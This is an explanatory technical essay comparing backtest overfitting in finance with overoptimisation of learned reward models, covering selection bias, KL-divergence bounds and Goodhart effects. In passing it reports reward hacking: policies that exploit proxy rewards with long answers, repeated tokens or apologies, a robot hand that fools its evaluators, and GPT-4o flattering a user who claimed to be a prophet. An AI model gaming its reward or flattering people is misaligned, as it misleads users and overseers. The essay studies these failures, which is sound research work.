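# What backtest overfitting research teaches about overoptimising learned reward models

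## Backtests, reward models and what they have in common

Backtest overfitting happens in finance when an investor tries many trading strategies on past prices and keeps the one that did best, which then earns less than it did in the test. Reward model overoptimisation happens in machine learning when developers adjust a language model to score ever higher on a learned measure of quality, and past some point its real quality levels off or drops. In both cases, people search hard for a high score that is only a stand-in for what they want. Finance has worked out corrections for this, but whether they carry over to reward models depends on why the score diverges from real quality.

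### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest simulates a trading strategy on historical market data and records the profits and losses it would have made. Most firms and portfolio managers rely on backtests to select strategies and allocate capital among them, according to *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013). *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a popular strategy, which is to own a share whenever its average price over a short recent window exceeds its average over a longer one. The rule doesn't specify the window lengths, so a researcher can try 5 and 20 days, then 10 and 50, and so on, and keep the pair with the best backtest. Each pair is one trial, and N is the number of trials.

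The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above that of a risk-free asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of returns per year gives the annual ratio. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 0.05% on an average day, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05 and, over 252 trading days, an annual ratio of about 0.8.

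A backtest only estimates a strategy's true Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the estimates for a strategy whose true ratio is zero are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, where y is the number of years in the backtest. Such a strategy has roughly a 16% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1 with one year of data, and about a 2% chance with four years.

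In-sample data are the data a researcher used to choose the strategy, while out-of-sample data played no part in the choice. The simplest check is to hold back some of the history and test the chosen strategy on it, but the researcher has often already seen the whole history, in which case the held-back part is not truly out-of-sample. Bailey and colleagues single out two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who avoided this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on new prices six months later.

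### How developers train and use a reward model

No formula gives the quality of an answer to an open question, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as a main reason why developers collect comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a person preferred, and M is the number of comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", but the annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources.

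A reward model turns comparisons into a score. It is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

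P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two units gives 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log P over the M comparisons, where P is the probability the model assigned to the label the person gave. A pair whose rewards differ by two units adds 0.13 to the total if the model ranks it correctly and 2.13 if it ranks it wrongly. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Unlike a Sharpe ratio of 3, a reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards from the same model.

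Developers can use the finished reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters step by step to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model a policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

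KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀:

D = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

With natural logarithms, the unit of D is the nat. D is zero when the policies are identical, and 1 if the optimised policy gives each of its responses about 2.7 times the probability that the starting policy gave it. Most developers subtract a multiple of D from the reward during reinforcement learning to keep the policy near its start. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this was still the most popular safeguard in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat D as a budget in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and ask how large a budget a given number of comparisons can support.

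For best-of-N, the divergence D = log N − (N − 1)/N depends only on N. It is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, the largest N tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper also reports that D is a poor way to compare optimisation across methods. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises D without changing the score or the quality.

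### The comparison, and where it is loose

| | Trading strategies | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| What one chooses | A strategy | A response (best-of-N) or a policy (reinforcement learning) |
| Data | Historical returns | Preference comparisons |
| Score | Backtest score, such as the Sharpe ratio | Proxy reward: the reward model's score |
| What one wants | Performance in live trading | True reward: the quality that the score is meant to measure |
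| Extent of the search | Number of trials, N | Amount of optimisation: number of samples N, or KL divergence D |

Backtests and reward models use data differently. A backtest scores each strategy directly on historical returns. A reward model is trained on preference comparisons and then scores new responses that no labeller has seen. Scoring the same response twice gives the same number, so the randomness comes from which comparisons were used in training, and any resulting error can affect many responses at once.

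The extent of the search is also easier to know for reward models. Bailey and colleagues complain that financial researchers almost never report how many strategies they tried. A developer who runs best-of-N, however, sets N in advance.

An investor eventually learns from live trading what a strategy earns, but nobody observes the true reward directly. Experiments on overoptimisation need many human judgements, which are expensive, so experimenters often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy, then grades the responses produced by optimising against that proxy. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion.

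### Three parts of the gap

Take a candidate that a search has picked. Let S be the score it received, L the score it would have received from unlimited data of the same kind, U the score that the same yardstick would give it under the conditions of actual use, and V its true value. Then

S − V = (S − L) + (L − U) + (U − V)

The term S − L comes from chance in finite data, and it is the only one of the three terms that more data of the same kind shrinks. L − U arises because a relation found in the data changes outside it, and U − V arises because the measure was wrong from the start.

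Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, from a random walk, in which past price changes carry no information about future ones. They then searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule entered on the 11th business day of the month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Its true Sharpe ratio was zero, but a test that did not adjust for the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero.

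For reward models, the closest thing to a clean demonstration comes from varying M, the number of comparisons used for training. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences barely better than random guessing. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher true reward after optimisation, as measured by their gold model. To check whether small datasets had simply meant too little training, they tried four passes over the same comparisons, which changed nothing, and one pass over four times as many, which did substantially better. The problem was therefore too little data, but chance may not explain all of it, because a larger set of comparisons also covers a wider range of responses.

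Markets provide good evidence that relations can change. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 company characteristics that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Portfolios built on them earned an average of 0.58% a month during the periods the original studies covered. Returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper bound on statistical bias, since some traders probably heard of the findings early, and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. No amount of earlier data would have shown that loss, because the trading that caused it had not happened yet.

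Answer length is the standard example for reward models. Suppose, as Gao and colleagues do, that the longer answer is always the better one in the training comparisons. The reward model will then score longer answers higher at any length, including lengths that no labeller saw and at which more words no longer help. Gao and colleagues also report seeing optimised policies in other experiments write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. A trading strategy moves outside its data mainly because time passes and other people act, whereas a policy does so because of the optimisation itself, and further optimisation takes it further out.

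L − U must also include error that arises even when nothing changes. A reward model may be too small to reproduce the labellers' preferences on familiar responses, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on.

Returns before trading costs are a plain example of a measure that was wrong from the start. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, rebuilt 204 published strategies and found an average return of 68 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a month in the original samples. After they charged each trade half the gap between buying and selling prices, and chose cheaper ways of trading where they could, the average was 44. Investors could never have earned the other 24, and a longer history of returns before costs would only have confirmed the inflated figure. The average after costs fell to 9 basis points after publication, and to 4 when they also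 excluded the years up to 2005, but those further declines reflect both chance and changed markets.

Preference labels can be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because its evaluators could not tell the difference. Flattery is a more familiar case. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they favour supportive answers over accurate ones. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot measure this part of the gap, because the gold model supplies both the labels and the standard for judging them.

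Leo Gao, writing as leogao in an online discussion of the paper, similarly distinguished between a train–test gap (the reward model is less valid on unfamiliar responses), a data–reward-model gap (the reward model does not capture the data perfectly) and an intent–data gap (the labels do not capture what people want). Gao thought the intent–data gap plausibly accounted for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

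The cause of an individual failure can be hard to identify. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and the training collapsed. Apologies may have been common among the preferred responses by chance, they may have marked better answers when used in moderation, or the labellers may simply have liked them. The high scores alone would not be enough to tell these explanations apart.

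### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Bailey and colleagues define overfitting as a model targeting particular observations rather than a general structure. For example, a researcher can overfit a trading strategy by tuning its settings until it skips the specific trades that lost money in the backtest. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. Some definitions cover only the fall. Aouad and colleagues, for example, describe a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, although they also mention performance that only plateaus. The wider definition suits a comparison with finance better, because an overfitted strategy often earns nothing rather than losing money.

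Lambert objects to treating overfitting and overoptimisation as the same thing. When a model overfits, it does better on its training data than on held-out data, but performance on both measures the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but that reward was never quite the right objective. His examples are verbose, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because quirks of the reward model's training gave them high scores.

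Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, which they quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite set of samples, while the actual objective includes performance on cases outside that set. On this view, a backtest is a proxy even if it measures the right quantity.

Lambert's example of repeated tokens suggests that the line between overfitting and optimising the wrong objective is less sharp than he draws it. A quirk in a reward model may well come from chance features of the comparisons it was trained on, which is overfitting, and Lambert lists this as a possible cause. Once the reward model is trained, the quirk is a fixed part of the objective, so the policy is optimised for the wrong objective. Finance also has both problems, since an investor who leaves out trading costs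 is optimising the wrong objective.

The distinction still matters for remedies. Regularisation, the standard treatment for overfitting, favours simpler models over those that fit the data most closely. A participant in the online discussion suggested that it might be the general solution if Goodhart's law covers both problems. Gao answered that regularisation probably helps a lot, but fails when the simplest rule consistent with the training data is a bad one or when the data themselves are flawed.

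## How choosing the highest score overstates it

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when each score is right on average. Auction bidders call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) adds that the problem gets much worse when optimising a complex policy against a trained model. The optimisation can exploit the model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

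Let A be the option with the highest true value and B the option with the highest estimate. B's estimate is at least as high as A's. If estimates are unbiased, A's estimate equals A's true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as B's. So B's estimate is, on average, at least as high as B's true value, and it is strictly higher if noise ever gives a worse option the highest estimate. The errors need not be independent or normally distributed.

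### Strategies without skill

Suppose a researcher backtests N strategies, none of which has any skill, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. If their errors are independent and normal, dividing each estimate by 1/√y leaves N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average value of the largest draw is the expected maximum, m(N). Bailey and colleagues use an approximation that works well for large N:

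m(N) ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant). The formula is a weighted average of two levels. A single draw exceeds the lower level with probability 1/N and the higher level with probability 1/(eN). For large N, the largest of the N draws roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean lies a fraction γ of the way from the lower level to the higher. With 100 strategies, the levels are 2.33 and 2.68, and the formula gives 2.53, compared with an exact value of 2.51.

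With five years of data, the noise in an annualised Sharpe ratio is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The best of 100 unskilled strategies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.45 × 2.51 = 1.12. One of those strategies picked in advance would have only a 0.6% chance of doing that well.

The expected maximum, m(N), grows slowly with the number of trials N. It is 1.54 for ten trials, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. It always stays below √(2 ln N), and the ratio of the two approaches one as N increases. Even a simple strategy can allow a large search. Bailey and colleagues point out that seven on/off settings give 128 configurations, enough for an expected best Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

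They also turn the calculation around and ask how long a backtest must be to keep the expected best result of N unskilled strategies down to a chosen Sharpe ratio, SR. Setting m(N)/√y equal to SR and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

y = (m(N)/SR)² years

| Trials, N | m(N) | √(2 ln N) | Expected best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Minimum backtest length for SR = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
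| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.69 | 2.4 years |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.12 | 6.3 years |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.45 | 10.5 years |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.72 | 14.8 years |

Bailey and colleagues warn that a researcher with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1 among strategies with no skill. This wording is too strong, although the arithmetic is right: their formula gives a minimum length of m(45)² = 2.24² = 5.0 years. With that much data, a Sharpe ratio of 1 is the average result for the best of 45 configurations, and the chance of exceeding it is about 44%. Keeping that chance to 5% would take more than nine years of data. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient for avoiding overfitting. The deflated Sharpe ratio, a later test, builds m(N) into the threshold a strategy must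 beat.

Longer histories give only limited protection against overstated scores. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) describes backtests of one to ten years as fairly common. Even with ten years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio passes 1 after only about 750 independent trials, and a computer can run far more than that.

All of these figures assume independent errors, which rules tested on the same prices rarely have. If the 8,800 calendar rules that Bailey and colleagues tried on a random walk had been independent, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on four years of data. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, about what 100 independent trials would produce. A single run can't give a precise estimate of that number, but a large overlap is plausible because many of the rules bought or sold only a day apart. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating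 the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds the few separate patterns behind many correlated series.

Pav also considers the case in which every pair of strategies has the same correlation ρ. Part of the noise then raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which strategy scores highest. The remaining noise is scaled by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the effect of the search, and the expected highest score among 100 strategies on five years of data falls from 1.12 to 0.56.

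On new data, the winner of such a search should earn nothing on average. In *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, Sun and Lyuu (2022) simulated a random walk of 800 days and chose the version of a buy-and-hold rule that did best over the first 400. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.62 over those days and about −1.02 over the next 400. The expected value for the second period was zero, and a Sharpe ratio measured over 400 days has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so chance can easily explain the negative result.

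### When candidates differ in true value

Real candidates are rarely all worthless, and selection overstates the winner less when one of them is clearly better. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all three had the same true value, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.85 on average. With true values one unit apart, the analyst picked the best option 73% of the time, and the average overstatement was 0.54. With true values three units apart, the analyst picked the best option 98% of the time, and the average overstatement was 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

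For reward models, it is more natural to treat true values as random too, because each sampled response has its own. Let X be a response's true reward and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normal, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts true reward from proxy reward. That slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Since Z is unrelated to X, the covariance is Var(X). Gao and colleagues call the resulting shortfall regressional Goodhart, following an earlier classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates. They prove that the formula also holds approximately when X is normal and Z has some other distribution confined to a narrow range.

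In best-of-100 sampling, if X and Z both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 proxy rewards averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. The fraction is one half, so the true reward of the chosen response averages 1.77, and the proxy overstates it by 1.77 on average. A perfect reward model would choose a response with a true reward of 2.51 on average, so the noise lowers the true reward by 0.73. The formula can correct the overstatement but can't recover this loss, because shrinking every score by the same fraction leaves the same response on top.

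The number of samples N doesn't appear in the formula. A proxy reward of 3.55 should be discounted by the same amount whether the response was the best of 100 or the only one sampled, because the other responses' scores carry no information about this one's true reward. The same formula applies to unskilled strategies. Their true Sharpe ratios don't vary, so the fraction is zero, and the expected true Sharpe ratio is zero whatever the backtest result.

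This depends on knowing Var(X), but investors don't know it. Without it, the number of trials matters again, because one high score among many ordinary ones suggests luck, and only the full set of trials shows how much the scores vary. James–Stein shrinkage, a standard statistical method, uses that variation to estimate how much to discount a high score.

The formula doesn't depend on where the errors come from, as long as they are unrelated to the true reward. For a Sharpe ratio, Z comes from chance in the historical returns, and doubling the length of the backtest halves Var(Z). A reward model's errors are fixed after training, but they act as noise in best-of-N sampling because each new response has its own error. Var(Z) includes errors from every cause, but training on more comparisons of the same kind reduces only the part due to chance.

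If the formula holds, the true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues note that the falls in true reward they measured must therefore have some other cause, or come from errors that break the formula's assumptions.

### From the number of samples to KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has no N, so researchers usually compare it with best-of-N by KL divergence. The formula for D under best-of-N follows from ranks alone. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. Under the starting policy, every rank is equally likely. The highest of N ranks has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is also how many times likelier best-of-N is to return a response of that rank than the starting policy is. D is the average logarithm of that ratio:

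D = ∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ ln(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because the mean of ln u under this density is −1/N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives an equivalent derivation.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is in general only an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, so it never more than doubles that response's probability. D therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and keeps growing with N.

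The formula fails here because the N samples contain many copies of the same response. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. For 1,000 samples and a δ of one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats. The formula is accurate for most long answers, where any exact wording is very unlikely, but it can be badly wrong for multiple-choice questions or one-word replies.

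### A limit on what selection can add

D also limits how much any form of selection can raise the average reward. Let r be the reward of a response, and suppose that its distribution under the starting policy π₀ has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every number t, the average of exp(t(r − r̄)) under π₀ is at most exp(t²σ²/2), where r̄ is the average reward under π₀. Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian. Then any policy π with divergence D from π₀ satisfies

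average reward under π − average reward under π₀ ≤ σ√(2D)

The proof, which Aouad and colleagues give in compact form, starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

E_π[f] ≤ D + ln E_π₀[exp(f)]

To see why, write w for the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀, so that D is the average of ln w under π. Then E_π[f] − D is the average of ln(exp(f)/w) under π. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so E_π[f] − D is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(f)/w under π. That average equals the average of exp(f) under π₀, because dividing by w turns an average under π into an average under π₀.

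Now set f = t(r − r̄) for some positive t. The left side becomes t times the gain in average reward, and the right side is at most D + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ D/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D).

For best-of-100, D is 3.62 nats and the bound is 2.69σ. The actual gain with normally distributed rewards is 2.51σ, so the bound is fairly tight. The bound also proves that m(N) stays below √(2 ln N), as claimed earlier, because D is less than ln N when N is above 1. Mroueh stresses that a better optimisation algorithm cannot beat this limit. Gao and colleagues found that proxy rewards eventually grew roughly in line with √D under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, although a straight line through all the best-of-N results fitted poorly.

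The same inequality applies to anything that varies from response to response, including the reward model's error Z. If Z has a sub-Gaussian distribution with parameter σ_Z under the starting policy, optimisation can raise the average error by at most σ_Z√(2D). In the best-of-100 example with equal variances, this limit is 2.69 and the actual overstatement is 1.77. The overstatement is well below the limit because selection acts on X and Z together, so it favours high values of X as well as large errors. If the errors have heavier tails, their average can grow faster. Mroueh shows that for one broader class of distributions the limit gains a term proportional to D, which eventually outgrows the square root.

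### Where the bound comes from

Aouad and colleagues trace the √D relationship to Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, before adding a limit of their own that depends on the number of comparisons. Russo and Zou had data analysts in mind. An analyst computes many estimates from one dataset, looks at the results, and chooses one to report. Each estimate has an error with sub-Gaussian parameter σ. They prove that the average error of the reported estimate is at most

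σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates. Mutual information measures how much the estimates influence the choice. It is the average KL divergence between the probabilities of each choice once the estimates are known and the probabilities before anyone has seen them. It therefore plays the same role as D, with the analyst's choice in place of the policy's response.

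If the analyst decides what to report before seeing the data, or chooses using one part of the data and estimates using another, independent part, I is zero and selection adds no bias. If the analyst reports the highest of N equally good candidates, each has the same chance of winning, so I = ln N and the bound is σ√(2 ln N). Picking at random from the ten highest of 100 reduces the bound from 3.03σ to 2.15σ, but often passes over the top candidate.

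A real difference between candidates also lowers I, because it makes the winner more predictable. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, each with a standard deviation of 1. All but one had a true value of zero. As they raised the remaining true value from 1 to 4, both the bias and the bound fell. The number of trials alone doesn't capture this effect, since N was 1,000 throughout.

How an analyst uses the data also affects the bias. In another of their examples, a researcher measures many biological markers, keeps the one whose readings vary most, and reports its average. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the sample variance is independent of the error in the sample mean, so this choice doesn't bias the average, even though it relies heavily on the data.

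Russo and Zou define an estimate's true value as its average over repeated datasets of the same kind. For a backtest, their bound therefore covers only the part of the gap due to chance, not the parts due to changed markets or omitted trading costs. The version for policies covers any error in the reward, but using it requires knowing how large those errors are under the starting policy, which can't be determined from the reward model's own scores.

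The right measure of dependence also varies with the tails of the estimates' distribution. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends Russo and Zou's approach to heavy-tailed estimates and concludes that mutual information is not fundamental to the problem.

### Why D does not put the two methods on one scale

A policy can drift without gaining any reward. Suppose that the starting policy opens one answer in 1,000 with a particular phrase, and that the phrase affects neither human judgements nor the reward model's scores. A new policy that always opens with this phrase, but otherwise writes the same answers, has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy. Best-of-N would need about 2,700 samples to reach the same divergence. But the new policy's average reward hasn't changed, and its answers haven't been selected for quality.

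Best-of-N uses divergence efficiently because it changes the probabilities of responses only according to their scores. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last, so divergence accumulates. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty on divergence, D grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-N it grows only with ln N.

The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher peak gold score. D remains useful for comparing runs of a single method, where they found consistent trends, but a developer can't use the value of D at which best-of-N starts to fail as a stopping point for reinforcement learning.

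## Why the true reward can fall and not merely lag

Independent normal noise in a reward model makes the true reward lag behind the proxy reward but can't make it fall. Yet in the main experiment on overoptimisation, by Gao and colleagues, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained the proxies on the rest. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score, shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero.

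One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, but averages over many questions followed two simple formulas, where d = √D:

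best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be accurate near that point.

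The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain would be gone at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

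Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning α stayed about the same, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty acted like early stopping, because it only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

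### What independent noise cannot explain

The formula for regressional Goodhart assumed normally distributed true rewards. With independent normal errors, the conclusion that true reward rises with proxy reward holds for any distribution of true rewards. Let the errors have variance σ², and let p(x) be the probability density of true reward x under the starting policy. Among responses with proxy reward s, the density of x is proportional to

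p(x) exp(−(s − x)²/(2σ²))

The only part of the exponent that involves both s and x is sx/σ², so raising s shifts weight towards higher true rewards. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected true reward rises with s at a rate equal to the variance of x at that score, divided by σ². A variance can't be negative, so the expected true reward never falls.

Wrong labels can't explain the measured fall either, since an experiment with a gold model has none. Gao and colleagues mainly blame what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those in the training comparisons, and the link between proxy and true reward is weaker for these responses. The reward model that learned to prefer longer answers at any length is an example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the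 same account.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise, and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation of the curves' shape, since they did not measure the two causes separately.

It does have a practical consequence. Suppose developers split reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the formula gives

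gold score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of a single round at the distance where the single round would peak. New comparisons would reduce the loss due to unfamiliar responses but leave the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

Finite data can still contribute to a fall, because the argument above rules out only independent normal noise. A reward model's chance errors are probably larger for kinds of response that were rare in its training data, so they needn't behave like noise of constant size.

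### Why the highest scores matter most

Best-of-N depends on the quality of the responses that the reward model ranks near the top. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose proxy score has rank u, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the derivation of D. Weighting Q by the density of the highest of N ranks gives the average true reward under best-of-N:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

Earlier work established this identity, and Gui and colleagues build on it. With 64 samples, 47% of the weight falls on the top 1% of ranks. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark that averages over ordinary responses and still fail under best-of-64.

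The gain from one more sample is

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ uᴺ(1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra response changes the result only if it beats the best so far. The weight on each small change in Q is therefore uᴺ(1 − u), the chance that all N earlier responses ranked below u and the new one ranks above it. This weight is never negative, so best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so a fall in Q near the 99th percentile has the most effect at about 100 samples.

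A test with few samples can't rule out a fall in true reward with more samples. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top 0.1% of responses, the average true reward of their best-of-10 picks differs by at most 1% of the range of true rewards. With 1,000 samples, the difference can be as much as 63% of the range.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Chasing the Tail*, 2025) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward, so errors among the responses with the highest proxy reward matter most. If a reward model ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half, then by their formula the policy's win rate against the starting policy rises from 50% to about 63% as the penalty weakens, then falls back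 towards 50%. If the reward model instead ranks the best 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the win rate soon approaches what a perfect reward model would give.

Their experiments suggest that good responses are also harder to rank. They scored responses with written checklists and compared the resulting preferences with those of a stronger judge. Counting ties as errors, the initial checklists agreed with the judge on 66% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Refining the checklists on varied, high-quality responses raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 48%, and policies trained with the refined checklists improved for longer before declining.

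### Three kinds of error

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error with density p. A response with proxy reward s has an error of s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is wrong, so the odds that it is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s).

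| Error distribution | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% | 51% |

*Probability that a response with proxy reward s is correct*

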